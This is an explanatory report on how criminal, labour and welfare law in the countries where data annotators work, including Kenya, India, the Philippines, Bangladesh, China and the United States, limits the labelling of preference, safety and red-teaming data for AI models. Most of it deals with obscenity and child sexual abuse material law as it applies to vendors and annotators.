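# How the law where data annotators work limits what AI models can be trained on

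## Who labels training data, where they work, and which laws reach them

Data annotators are paid to work on the examples used to train and test AI models. They label pictures, rank a chatbot's answers, write sample answers and check what a model has produced. The companies that build large AI models buy most of this work from outsourcing firms and online platforms. The annotators live in Kenya, India, the Philippines, Colombia, China, the United States and many other countries. An annotator in Nairobi works under Kenyan law even when the client is in San Francisco. Some of the material is violent or sexual, and countries differ on whether a person may view, keep or send it, and on what employers owe workers who have to handle it. The law of the labelling country (the country where the annotator is physically at work) may therefore shape the model, but whether it does is an empirical question.

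### How a label gets into a model

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, nearly all of it unlabelled. It gains most of its knowledge at this stage, including its knowledge of unpleasant subjects. Developers use labelled data afterwards, mainly to shape how the model behaves.

One kind of label is preference data, meaning judgments about which of two answers is better. Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that her business plan is bad. Answer A is brutal, answer B is honest and kind, and the annotator picks B. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), a study that the labelling company Scale AI commissioned, describes annotators weighing competing answers for tone, ethical norms and harm as well as accuracy. Nobody can show annotators every answer a model will ever give, so developers train a second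 model, the reward model, to predict the picks. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual set-up, the predicted chance that a person prefers B to A is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A)).

If B scores 1.5 and A scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that an annotator picks B is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' picks across many thousands of pairs. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. On a subject where annotators made no picks, the reward model extrapolates its score from other subjects.

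Safety data consists of labelled examples of harmful or disallowed content. For example, an annotator marks "this traffic is killing me" as harmless and "I know where you live and I'm coming tonight" as a threat. From many such examples, a developer trains a filter, a program that estimates the probability that a new message is a threat and blocks the message if that probability is above some cut-off, say 0.8. The developer can run the filter on users' requests, on the model's replies, or on raw text before training. The same examples can also teach the chatbot what to refuse. The decisions of content moderators, who screen posts for social media companies, also become training data for automated detection (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid*).

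In red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find and fix the failures. *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, Rojas's report for the news agency AFP, describes workers suing Scale AI in the United States who said they had to converse with a chatbot on topics like "How to poison a person?" The tester records a pass if the model refuses, but if it answers, the conversation becomes a new example for training or testing.

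These jobs put annotators in different legal positions. Annotators who rank two answers read what a model wrote. Those who label examples for a filter often receive the harmful material itself, and perhaps store it. Red teamers try to make the model produce such material, which under some laws may come close to making it themselves.

### From developer to annotator

AI developers get annotation work done through vendors, and usually use several. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research centre SOMO, Silva used public sources to identify at least 30 vendors used by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their annotators may work elsewhere. The list is probably incomplete, because Amazon,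 Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used.

Vendors come in two main forms. Outsourcing firms such as Sama, which operates in Kenya and Uganda, mostly have people work in offices on short contracts. Platforms such as Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, pass tasks to people at home and classify them as independent contractors. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Indian research institute Aapti wrote for the German development agency, also describes some arrangements in between. Microsoft runs an internal system on which its staff post small tasks for workers recruited by outside vendors. Some developers also keep small in-house teams for sensitive work, though labour at headquarters costs more. A developer can turn to these teams when an outside vendor will not take a job.

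Data-labelling supply chains are hard to trace, even for the workers in them. Participants in GIZ's African consultation described layers of subcontracting that left workers unsure who was responsible for their wages or mental health care. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite an investigation in which Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. Pidoux and colleagues heard from a Kenyan-based moderators' union that some contracts describe annotators as "customer service representatives". Annotators' nationality doesn't reliably show where they work either. Rojas interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels for five platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia. A non-disclosure agreement stops her from naming one of the firms she worked for.

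### How many annotators, and where

Nobody knows how many people label training data, and the published figures count different things. For the United States, Oxford Economics estimated that the industry supported earning opportunities for nearly 200,000 people in 2024, after adjusting for people who work on several platforms, plus about 9,000 full-time jobs. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, had some interest in a high estimate. The Chinese government counts about 140,000 people employed in annotation, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), but that figure covers only seven pilot cities. The programme will grow to 39 cities, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026).

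Singh (2026), in *How India's Labour Laws Fail To Protect Workers Behind AI Content Moderation*, reports that India had 70,000 annotators in 2021 and that nearly 60% of the sector's revenue came from the United States. The news site Context had earlier reported 50,000 freelancers and 20,000 full-time staff, which adds up to the same total. It also published a forecast by the industry body NASSCOM of up to a million full-time and part-time workers by 2030. Because the 2021 figure is old, the number today could be almost anywhere between 70,000 and a million.

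Pidoux and colleagues knew of no official statistics for Africa. They identified 17 firms, ten of which have active operations on the continent, spread over 43 of its 55 countries. The few figures for Kenya come mostly from WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). The Data Labelers Association there has 1,100 members, and its vice-president says that it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. If he is right, its members are a small fraction of the workforce. The size of the workforce in the Philippines is also unclear. GIZ estimates that tens of thousands of moderators work there for Western platforms. Manila Bulletin's *Digital sweatshops* gives a figure of two million, but this is a former official's own estimate and covers online freelancers of all kinds.

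The same problem affects the most quoted global estimate. In *Working Without Borders*, Datta, Rong and colleagues (2023) estimated for the World Bank that between 154 and 435 million people do online gig work of any kind, and warned that no reliable data exist. The low figure comes from web scraping and website traffic, and the high one from a survey that includes people who do gig work only marginally. A companion World Bank note, *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, estimates that almost 156 million people do microwork (small online tasks, including labelling), which is more than the low estimate for all online gig work. The sociologist Casilli (2023) questioned the total in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*. Du and Okolo nonetheless present the range as a count of "data laborers", although it covers all online gig work.

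Rough numbers may be enough for the legal question. Annotators work under dozens of legal systems, and a good many work in the client country, where the developer is based. The American count is the largest of the national counts, though these aren't comparable. The work at the top of the market is also changing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals and people with new advanced degrees training AI systems, and Rojas found a Scale AI subsidiary offering experts $30 to $50 an hour. None of the headcounts break annotators down by what they label, so people who outline pedestrians are counted together with people who read threats.

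### The rules that apply to them

Criminal law on content applies to almost everyone in a territory, including annotators, whatever their job title. It includes obscenity law, which covers sexual material involving adults, and the law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to hold or produce in most countries. A good purpose, such as building a filter, exempts annotators only if the statute says so.

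Employment law governs pay, hours, dismissal and injury, but its protection depends heavily on a worker's employment status. Experts whom GIZ consulted on South Asia said annotators are widely misclassified as independent contractors, which excludes them from minimum-wage and social security rules. A platform worker can therefore face the full risk of criminal law with little protection from employment law. Rojas notes that Kenya has no law specific to annotation.

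Welfare rules limit or set conditions on a worker's exposure to disturbing content. Some are in safety statutes and so overlap with employment law, while others exist only in a contract or a company policy. Singh argues that India's new safety code lists occupational diseases such as asbestosis but ignores psychological injury. The main recent international change is the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), which the International Labour Organization's conference adopted on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the convention covers online data labelling and guarantees workers a safe and healthy working environment whether or not they count as employees. It will bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States, home to the largest AI developers, voted against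 it. Delegates ran out of time to finish the companion recommendation, which was to give detailed guidance, so it remains largely unclear what the guarantee means for someone who looks at violent images all day.

China is unusual in having a standard specifically for annotation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, finalized in April 2025. Georgetown University translators of the draft note that its concept of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Such a standard can affect labels directly by defining which answers count as unsafe, whereas an obscenity statute mostly affects which material annotators may handle.

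Vendor contracts and platform terms add private rules to public law. Anthropic told Rojas that its subcontractors must follow rules on the wellbeing of people who handle sensitive content and pay at least $16 an hour. OpenAI said it has strict rules on workplace safety, and Scale AI said it always warns workers about sensitive topics and lets them break off a task. These are the companies' own descriptions, and confidentiality makes them hard to check. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 42 of 63 respondents, nearly all of them content moderators, listed strict confidentiality agreements among their problems. Private terms can also remove protections. Silva cites a platform used by Google that made workers waive collective legal action. Still, a developer can use contracts to impose the same terms on vendors in every country, which a statute cannot do.

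### What a local rule can do to a labelling job

A developer might want annotators to rank 10,000 pairs of answers to requests for erotic fiction, to teach its model which content is acceptable. If it offers the job to a vendor in a country with strict laws, those laws could affect the work in four ways.

Local laws could forbid a labeling task outright by making it a crime to show certain text to staff, or they could leave it legal but make it more expensive. Suppose an annotator costs the vendor $4 an hour and ranks 20 pairs in that time, so a batch of 10,000 pairs costs $2,000. A welfare rule that limits exposure to half a shift, on full pay, doubles the cost to $4,000 if the annotator is idle for the other half, but barely changes it if she labels street scenes instead. Few developers of large models would notice either sum. The vendor might also refuse a lawful job because its lawyers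 are unsure, its staff object or it fears bad press. Such refusals can extend well beyond what the statute prohibits. The job could also move to another country. Silva argues that the work can move quickly because it is digital, and that the threat of losing it pressures governments to keep protections weak.

Labellers in Kenya say that Remotasks suddenly cut off their access in March 2024. Its parent company says it closed accounts for breaches of internal rules. Neither side attributes the loss of work to Kenyan law.

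In all four cases something changes in the labelling country, but the developer may still end up with its 10,000 rankings. A limit on what people in one place can label is therefore much weaker than a limit on what a model can learn. Local law restricts training only if every substitute also fails: annotators elsewhere, the developer's own staff, labels that already exist, and AI labelling, in which a model does the ranking. That condition is hard to meet when the text is in English and there are annotators in dozens of countries. It is easier to meet where nearly all countries forbid the same material, as with CSAM, or where the work needs a local skill. Du and Okolo expect automated moderation to do badly on Sheng, a Kenyan variety of Swahili. A developer that wants a filter for threats in Sheng needs people who speak it, most of whom live under Kenyan law.

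Without any labels for sexual or violent content, a model would still learn about sex and violence from its unlabelled training text. But it would probably handle these subjects unpredictably, sometimes refusing a medical question and sometimes writing something it should not. A legal limit on labelling might therefore reduce safety more than capability.

The evidence is fragmentary. Statutes and rulings establish what a vendor may lawfully do, and contracts that ended show that work stopped, but seldom why. Surveys, audits and testimony describe what annotators see. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 workers in six countries investigated their own workplaces, and Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported on Kenyans whose labour is behind sex chatbots. Developers describe in their papers how they used labels, and experimenters can swap one source of labels for another and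 measure the resulting model. But no study seems to have traced a single rule from the statute through a vendor's decision and a gap in the data to a measurable difference in a model.

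## What obscenity law allows an annotator to see, send and keep

Legislators wrote most obscenity statutes with booksellers and cinemas in mind, so the statutes are hard to apply to an annotator who ranks two erotic stories for a chatbot. She receives and reads the stories, perhaps keeps a copy on her computer for a few minutes, and sends back only the letter A or B. Since that letter is not obscene, whether she has broken the law depends on whether the stories are obscene and whether the local statute covers receiving, reading or keeping them. The vendor usually faces greater legal risk because it passes the stories on.

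This section covers sexual material involving adults. Harsher laws apply to CSAM, to intimate images shared without consent and, in some countries, to extreme pornography.

### Kenya

Section 181 of Kenya's 1930 Penal Code makes it a crime to produce or possess obscene material for trade, distribution or public exhibition. The section, reproduced in Sheriaplex's *Section 181 of Penal Code CAP 63*, covers writings, drawings, photographs and films. It also covers importing or conveying the material for those purposes, and taking part in any business "concerned with any such matters or things". The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 7,000 shillings, about $54. There is no exemption for research, moderation or any other work.

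A prosecutor could argue that a labelling vendor fits this wording because it imports obscene writings, keeps them in the course of trade and runs a business concerned with them. The defence would answer that the section is titled "Traffic in obscene publications", and that a firm isn't trafficking when it shows a story to twenty employees under a confidentiality agreement. Kenyan courts give weight to titles, as a dispute over a missing word in a newer statute illustrates.

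The newer statute is the cybercrime law, Kenya Law's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes* (2018). Its section 24 is titled "Child pornography", and three of the four paragraphs that define the offence use that phrase. Paragraph (c), on downloading and transmitting, uses only the word "pornography". The Act defines that word to include erotic or lewd scenes designed to arouse, whatever the age of the people in them. If paragraph (c) is taken literally, an annotator in Nairobi who downloaded such a picture of two adults could face 25 years in prison and a fine of 20 million shillings, about $155,000.

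The Bloggers Association of Kenya raised this possibility when it asked the courts to strike the section down. In *The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE) v The Honourable Attorney General* (2020), the High Court judge refused, relying on the section's title to conclude that it criminalizes child pornography. The association appealed, and on 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal also upheld the section. The court dismissed the argument that the wording could cover adult content, according to the association's *Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act Court Of Appeal judgment summary* (2026). This account is fairly credible because it comes from the side that lost on this point. Paragraph (c) is therefore probably not a concern for annotators, although Parliament has never restored the missing word.

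More litigation is coming, but it concerns other sections. The Court of Appeal also struck down two offences of publishing false information, and in July the Supreme Court of Kenya let a late appeal go ahead in *The Speaker, National Assembly v The Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE)* (2026), where the arguments were about those offences. The Parliament of Kenya's *The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025), in force since 4 November 2025, changes little for adult material because its provisions on sexual content mention only minors. *High Court strikes down State website-blocking powers in Cybercrimes Act* (Gichigi, 2026) reports that the High Court has since removed one of those provisions, which let a state committee have websites blocked without a court order.

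Section 37 of the cybercrime law is a more realistic worry. It punishes anyone who transfers or publishes "the intimate or obscene image of another person" with up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 200,000 shillings, or both. The wording does not require that the person in the image objected. A vendor could therefore commit the offence by forwarding a photograph of a consenting adult performer, but an annotator could not commit it just by looking at the photograph. The section does not cover text, and it arguably does not cover AI-generated images that depict no real person. *Publishing false statements is not a crime* (Walter, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal upheld everything except the two false-information offences, so section 37 is still in force.

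The Act's harassment offence covers indecent or grossly offensive communications that affect the recipient, so an annotator who never agreed to see explicit material might try to use it against whoever assigned the task. But the 2020 judgment treats the offence as aimed at harassing conduct, and an ordinary labelling queue probably doesn't qualify.

Neither section 181 nor section 37 defines "obscene". The High Court judge thought no single definition was workable and left courts to interpret the word case by case. As guidance, he quoted the three-part test from *Miller v. California*, a 1973 US Supreme Court decision. A vendor's lawyer in Nairobi who is advising a client therefore has to guess which erotic stories a magistrate would find obscene.

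### India and the Philippines

India has a general obscenity offence and two electronic ones. The general offence was section 292 of the Penal Code until July 2024, when section 294 of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the new criminal code, replaced it. *Free Speech in India*, a 2019 guide, describes the old section as covering selling, distributing, exhibiting or circulating obscene material, possessing it for any of those purposes, and taking part in or profiting from a business that does these things. The old section also covered attempts. The new code keeps this structure and adds the display of content in electronic form.

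The electronic offences matter more for annotation. Sections 67 and 67A of the Information Technology Act punish anyone who publishes or transmits obscene or sexually explicit material electronically, or who causes someone else to do so. The maximum for a first offence is three years in prison under section 67 and five under section 67A. Sending a file to even one person counts as transmitting it. Neither section mentions possession or viewing. The omission looks deliberate, because the neighbouring section on material involving children does list browsing and downloading. *Free Speech in India* also concludes that merely accessing adult pornography is not usually a crime.

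Indian law also has an exception for publications that serve the public good in the interest of science, literature, art or learning. A vendor could reasonably argue that training a safety filter is science, but the argument is weaker for a commercial chatbot that writes erotica. A defendant would have to prove at trial that the exception applies, and wouldn't know before then whether the argument would succeed.

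Article 201 of the Philippines' Revised Penal Code punishes writers whose obscene literature is published with their knowledge, editors who publish it, and people who sell, give away or exhibit films, prints or literature "offensive to morals". The penalty is six to twelve years in prison, a fine, or both, and the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 raises it by one degree if the offender used information technology. In *Fernando v. Court of Appeals* (2006), the Philippine Supreme Court held that possessing obscene material is not an offence under the article without an intention to sell, exhibit or give it away. The court reasoned that the law's purpose is to stop dissemination to the public.

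The same Act of 2012 created an offence called cybersex, which means taking part in, or running, a lascivious exhibition of sexual organs or sexual activity by computer "for favor or consideration". Paid annotation of sexual images on a computer comes uncomfortably close to this wording. In *Disini v. Secretary of Justice* (2014), the Supreme Court tied the offence to prostitution and pornography conducted as a business. Such a business pays people to exhibit, whereas annotators are paid to look. This distinction seems sound, but it comes from the court's interpretation of the statute, not its wording.

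### A broad ban and a narrow one

Bangladesh bans much more than these three countries do. Its Pornography Control Act of 2012 prohibits producing, keeping, carrying, supplying, buying, selling and displaying pornography. The Act's definition covers books and leaflets as well as video and pictures, but excludes visual material with artistic or educational value. An annotator in Dhaka who stores an explicit image to rank it therefore faces a legal risk that an annotator in Hyderabad does not.

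US law is much more permissive. Under *Miller*, sexual material is obscene only if it meets three conditions. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The work must depict sexual conduct, as defined by state law, in a patently offensive way. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value as a whole. Most commercial pornography is not prosecuted. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects private possession of obscene material at home but gives no right to distribute it.

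The table compares the laws as they apply to adult material. "For circulation" is shorthand for trade, distribution or public exhibition.

| Country | Make | Transmit | Possess | View | Text as well as images? | Exemption for work? | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Crime if for circulation | Crime if for circulation; separate crime to transfer an obscene image of another person | Crime if for circulation | No offence | Yes under section 181; images only under section 37 | No | Vendor most clearly; annotator on a broad reading; client in principle |
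| Philippines | Crime for authors of published obscene literature | Crime to sell, give away or exhibit | Only with intent to sell, give away or exhibit | No offence | Yes under article 201; cybersex offence concerns visual exhibition | No | Authors, publishers, sellers and exhibitors |
| India | Crime if for circulation | Crime, even to one recipient | Crime if for circulation | No offence | Yes | No, but a public-good exception for science, literature, art and learning | Sender, anyone who causes the sending, and company managers |
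| Bangladesh | Crime | Crime | Crime | Not listed separately, but viewing often means keeping a copy | Yes | No, but the definition omits visual material of artistic or educational value | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies it |
| United States | Crime only if obscene under *Miller* and for distribution | Crime only if obscene under *Miller* | No offence at home | No offence | Yes in principle | California has a defence for scientific or educational purposes | Distributor |

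Viewing obscene material is in itself lawful almost everywhere, and most countries punish possession only when it is for some further purpose. The offence that recurs across countries is passing the material on, which vendors do as part of their work. All five countries' laws can apply to text, so a developer cannot avoid them by using only written stories, though several of the additional offences cover only images.

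### One story and one picture in four cities

A developer in California wants annotators in Nairobi, Manila, Hyderabad and San Francisco to rank its model's answers about sex. It sends them an explicit story and an explicit photograph, both featuring consenting adults. In Nairobi, Manila and Hyderabad, a local vendor receives the files and shows them to staff in an office.

The story creates some risk for the vendor in Nairobi. If a court found it obscene and read section 181 broadly, the vendor would be importing and holding obscene writing by way of trade. Passing the photograph to staff could be a second offence, since it is a transfer of an image of another person under section 37. The annotator who reads the story, looks at the photograph and picks A has transferred nothing. She could be liable only under the clause on taking part in a business, and a court would have to read "traffic"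 very broadly to apply that clause to her.

The legal risk is lower in Manila. The annotator does not sell, exhibit or give away either item. The vendor shows them only to a closed group of employees, so the Supreme Court's reasoning about public dissemination favours the vendor. The photograph is slightly riskier because of the cybersex offence.

Transmitting either the story or the photograph may be illegal in Hyderabad, and the vendor does so every time it loads one into an annotator's queue. The developer "causes" the transmission, while the annotator again only receives the material. If the vendor is a company, section 85 of the Information Technology Act extends liability to the people in charge of its business, so the local manager may face the greatest legal risk.

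Neither item is likely to be a legal problem for the annotator in San Francisco. Even if a jury found the story obscene, California's defence for scientific or educational purposes might cover the work.

The California developer has committed no offence at home unless the material is obscene under the *Miller* test, in which case federal law also prohibits sending it abroad by computer. Section 181 still allows a trial in Kenya if any one element of the offence took place there, and Indian and Philippine cybercrime law can reach foreign senders too. But extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries, and sending an ordinary explicit story isn't a crime in California. In practice, the legal risk falls on people the local police can arrest, who have the least influence over what the developer sends.

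Small changes to the job can change these results considerably. A platform worker who labels at home may keep the files on her own laptop, so she bears the legal risk of possession instead of the vendor. An annotator who writes sample answers makes the material herself and transmits it back. A red teamer who gets a chatbot to write an explicit story arguably causes its production and, in India, its transmission. A cautious vendor in Hyderabad might therefore accept a ranking job but refuse a writing job on the same subject. The developer would then get Indian annotators' rankings of erotic answers but would have to obtain human-written examples elsewhere.

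### How one employer reads these laws

EverAI, a company that makes adult AI products, has published an undated hiring guide that sorts countries into three tiers. The tiers reflect the company's own assessment of the legal risk a candidate would run by working for an adult platform from their home country. Red means a high criminal risk in any position. Yellow means a partial or changing risk, mainly in roles that handle content. Green means that adult content is legal under ordinary regulation.

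Before making an offer to a red-tier candidate, the recruiter must email them a warning that the job could expose them to criminal liability, and the candidate must confirm by email that they understand. Yellow-tier candidates get a briefing specific to the role. The company does not refuse to hire from any country. It encourages people in higher-risk places to take independent legal advice, and describes the guide as a tool for flagging risks, not as legal advice.

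EverAI reads the statutes broadly. It warns that in red countries even staff who never handle content may be at risk "simply by being employed", which is roughly what the "takes part in any business" clauses in Kenya and India would mean on their broadest reading. It also assumes that the red-tier bans treat AI-generated and filmed material alike. This assumption is reasonable for a general ban such as Bangladesh's, but less obviously right for an offence like Kenya's section 37, which requires an image of another person.

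The guide is evidence that at least one employer takes these laws into account when recruiting. But it handles the risk by disclosing it and leaving the choice to the worker, so the work still gets done, possibly in the red country. An annotator's signature does not make an unlawful act lawful, and it might help a prosecutor show that she knew what the job involved. Disclosure is still better than silence, because many annotators learn what is in the queue only when it appears on the screen.

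EverAI's case is also unusual because adult content is its product. A vendor that labels a few thousand explicit messages so that a bank's chatbot will refuse them is much further from the business these statutes target. It would have a better defence, and so perhaps less reason to consult a lawyer.

### China regulates the labelling itself

China's criminal law punishes producing or spreading obscene material for profit, much as the statutes above do, but the state also regulates annotation. Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear labelling rules, train their annotators and spot-check the accuracy of labels. A national annotation standard, in effect since November 2025, adds more detailed requirements for the labelling platform, the written rules, the annotators and the checking of their work. It treats safety annotation separately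 from annotation that makes a model more useful. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have to satisfy regulators in some other way.

A companion standard on generative AI services lists obscene content among 31 kinds of risk that developers must guard against. A developer can hardly train a filter for obscenity without examples of it, so under the Chinese rules somebody presumably has to look at material that the criminal law forbids people to spread. Strict obscenity law can apparently coexist with the labelling of obscene material when the state wants the labels.

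Chinese annotators have less freedom in how they label erotic material than in whether they view it. An annotator in San Francisco might rank one erotic story above another because it is better written. Under the Chinese rules, annotators in any city are expected to label both stories unsafe. The model then learns to refuse, and the data contain little about what a good answer would have been.

### Does anyone enforce these laws against annotators?

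In the countries discussed here, there seems to be no public record of an annotator or labelling vendor being prosecuted for handling adult sexual material, and the closest cases involve other people.

In *Andama v DPP* (2019), the High Court of Kenya struck down section 84D of the Kenya Information and Communications Act, which made it an offence to publish obscene information electronically. The defendant who challenged it was a blogger, Cyprian Nyakundi. Citizen Digital's *Court declares law criminalizing publishing of obscene information unconstitutional* reports that prosecutors had charged him over posts about politicians, including one that they called obscene material about Nairobi's governor that could "deprave and corrupt" the public against him. Human Rights Watch's *Courts strike down repressive laws* (2019) reports that the court struck the section down because it was so vague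 that accused people had difficulty defending themselves. The case shows that Kenyan authorities were willing to use an obscenity law, but against political speech. The ruling also suggests that a vendor charged under section 181 could argue that the word "obscene" is too vague, although the High Court rejected that argument about section 37 a year later.

An Indian case comes closer to annotation. After a user offered an obscene video for sale on the auction site Baazee.com in 2004, the police pursued the company's chief executive and the manager of its trust and safety team, which was supposed to keep such listings off the site. In *Sharat Babu Digumarti v. Government of NCT of Delhi* (2016), the Supreme Court ended the case against the manager. It held that the Information Technology Act, as the special law for electronic material, displaced the general obscenity offence, and he no longer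 faced a charge under the Act. The ruling came twelve years after the listing, and that delay might make a vendor's manager in Hyderabad cautious despite the result. The new criminal code also expressly mentions electronic content, so the court's division between the two laws may not hold.

In 2025, a Shanghai court convicted two people behind the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit, because their chatbot wrote sexual conversations for paying users. They appealed. The prosecution targeted those who ran and profited from the service, as most obscenity statutes do.

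An absence of cases is weak evidence about the law's effect, because there are two possible explanations. Vendors may fear the law so much that they refuse explicit work, in which case the law has a large effect and there is nobody to prosecute. Or the police may not know or care what happens inside a labelling office, and vendors may accept the work without worrying about the law, in which case it has no effect. Workers in Kenya and India describe labelling explicit material, which suggests that the law does not deter every vendor, but vendors that refuse such work would not appear in these accounts.

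The Kenya Film Classification Board still cites section 181 to the public. *How Courts Are Narrowing the CMCA's Reach Against Journalists* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a guide that Kenyan officials issued in September 2026, which sets out what police and prosecutors must prove for each cybercrime offence. The guide could make charges under section 37 more consistent or more frequent. But an investigator would first have to learn what a vendor's staff were looking at, and confidentiality agreements make that difficult.

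The statutes set an upper limit on what a cautious vendor might refuse on legal grounds, but they don't show how cautious vendors are. A vendor may accept unlawful work because a $54 fine is trivial compared with the value of the contract, although two years in prison is not. Good evidence that an obscenity law limits training would be a case where a developer offered the same job to vendors in two countries, one accepted, the other refused on legal advice, and nothing could replace the missing labels.

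## Material that is illegal to label almost anywhere

If a vendor in Hyderabad refuses to label adult material, the developer can usually find one in San Francisco that will. Changing vendors does not make it legal to label child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because the developer commits a crime merely by holding it. Suppose a company in California plans to have annotators in Manila label 10,000 abuse images to train a filter that recognizes them. The company breaks US law when it acquires the images and again when it sends them abroad. The vendor breaks Philippine law when it receives them, and the annotators may break it by opening them. If the company moved the job to Nairobi, equivalent Kenyan laws would apply, with different sentences.

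More than 170 countries have ratified a United Nations protocol of 2000 that requires them to criminalize producing, distributing, importing and exporting child sexual abuse material, and possessing it for those purposes. National laws differ on some details, such as whether the ban covers drawings. Japan's does not, but a developer in London would risk prosecution for keeping sexual drawings of children that annotators in Tokyo had labelled.

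### Who may hold it, train on it or generate it

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what different groups may do with CSAM images, mainly under US law. Kale works at Carnegie Mellon University and Portnoff at Thorn, a child-safety organization that develops detection tools.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
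| Access CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with limited exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Hotlines such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children collect reports of child sexual abuse material and help to get it removed. They also share lists of hashes, short codes that a program computes from files, for known images. If a file's hash is on a list, the file can be identified as a known image without anyone having to look at it.

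The exceptions for developers are narrow. US providers that discover CSAM on their services must report it and follow rules on retaining it. In certain cases they may convert the images into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a picture, and train a detector on those. To do anything more, they need to partner with a hotline or the police. These exceptions favour companies that already run large platforms, since a developer with few users will discover little. They are also of little use to a vendor that collects images to order, as Sama did with a batch of 1,400 for OpenAI, if some of the images turn out to be illegal.

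### Images in client countries and labelling countries

US federal law makes it a crime to make, distribute, receive or possess sexual images of real children, or to deliberately view them online. The law on AI-generated images is more complicated. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court held in 2002 that wholly synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 with a law aimed at obscene synthetic images.

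On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court considered that law in the case of a man who, prosecutors allege, made such images on his laptop with an image generator. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) upheld the dismissal of the charge of possessing them, relying on *Stanley*, the ruling on private possession at home. The decision does almost nothing for AI developers, because the charges of producing and distributing the images still stand, *Stanley* does not cover possession in a labelling office, and the decision applies only to images of children who do not exist. Lee also expressed concern about the precedents, which only the Supreme Court can change.

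*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) points out that the United Kingdom has no equivalent of this constitutional protection. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 treats photorealistic AI images like photographs, and a 2009 statute covers cartoons and other unrealistic images. Under the 1978 Act, people can plead a legitimate reason for holding or showing an image but not for making one, and the courts treat downloading a file as making a copy of it. There is a narrow exception for making an image when necessary to prevent or investigate crime, but it would be risky for a company to rely on it. A good purpose is therefore a weak defence for a tester who gets a model to generate an image.

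The countries where annotators work are about as strict. Republic Act 11930, the Philippines' 2022 statute on online child abuse, makes it an offence to possess CSAM or deliberately access it, even with no intent to distribute it. The offence covering adult pornography requires that intent. The Act also covers computer-generated images and material that presents adults as children.

Section 67B of India's Information Technology Act punishes browsing, collecting and downloading child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as well as sending it. A separate 2012 child protection statute makes it a crime to store CSAM with intent to share it. In *Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed a High Court decision that had treated private downloading as lawful, and held that courts may infer intent to share from a person's failure to delete or report the file. An annotator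 in India who comes across such an image in an ordinary queue should therefore report it. A vendor that labelled and stored the image instead would be creating evidence against itself.

In Kenya, the cybercrime offence with the 25-year maximum sentence covers possessing and downloading CSAM, including realistic images and images of people who only appear to be children. The section has a defence for publications that serve the public good in science or learning, but no court seems to have considered whether training a filter qualifies. None of these three countries appears to have a procedure for licensing AI developers or their vendors to handle CSAM.

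### Written material

Most preference data is text, and the law on text is much less uniform. The US federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions. A written story is illegal only if it is obscene under the *Miller* test, and prosecutors seldom bring such cases. In England and Wales, it is a crime to publish obscene writing, send indecent messages, or possess written guidance on abusing children, but there is no general offence of possessing a story.

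The Philippine statute expressly covers written representations, so an annotator in Manila who keeps a sexual story about a child may commit the same offence as one who keeps a picture. India's child protection statute covers only visual material, but section 67B of the Information Technology Act also punishes creating text. Kenya's cybercrime offence covers visual and audio material, so stories fall under the old obscenity section of the Penal Code.

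A developer might therefore be able to move a labeling job to another country if it involves text but not if it involves images. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a sexual story about a child, and an annotator has to choose between answer A, which complies, and answer B, which refuses. Possessing answer A could be a crime in Manila but is probably lawful in San Francisco, though few companies would want to rely on that.

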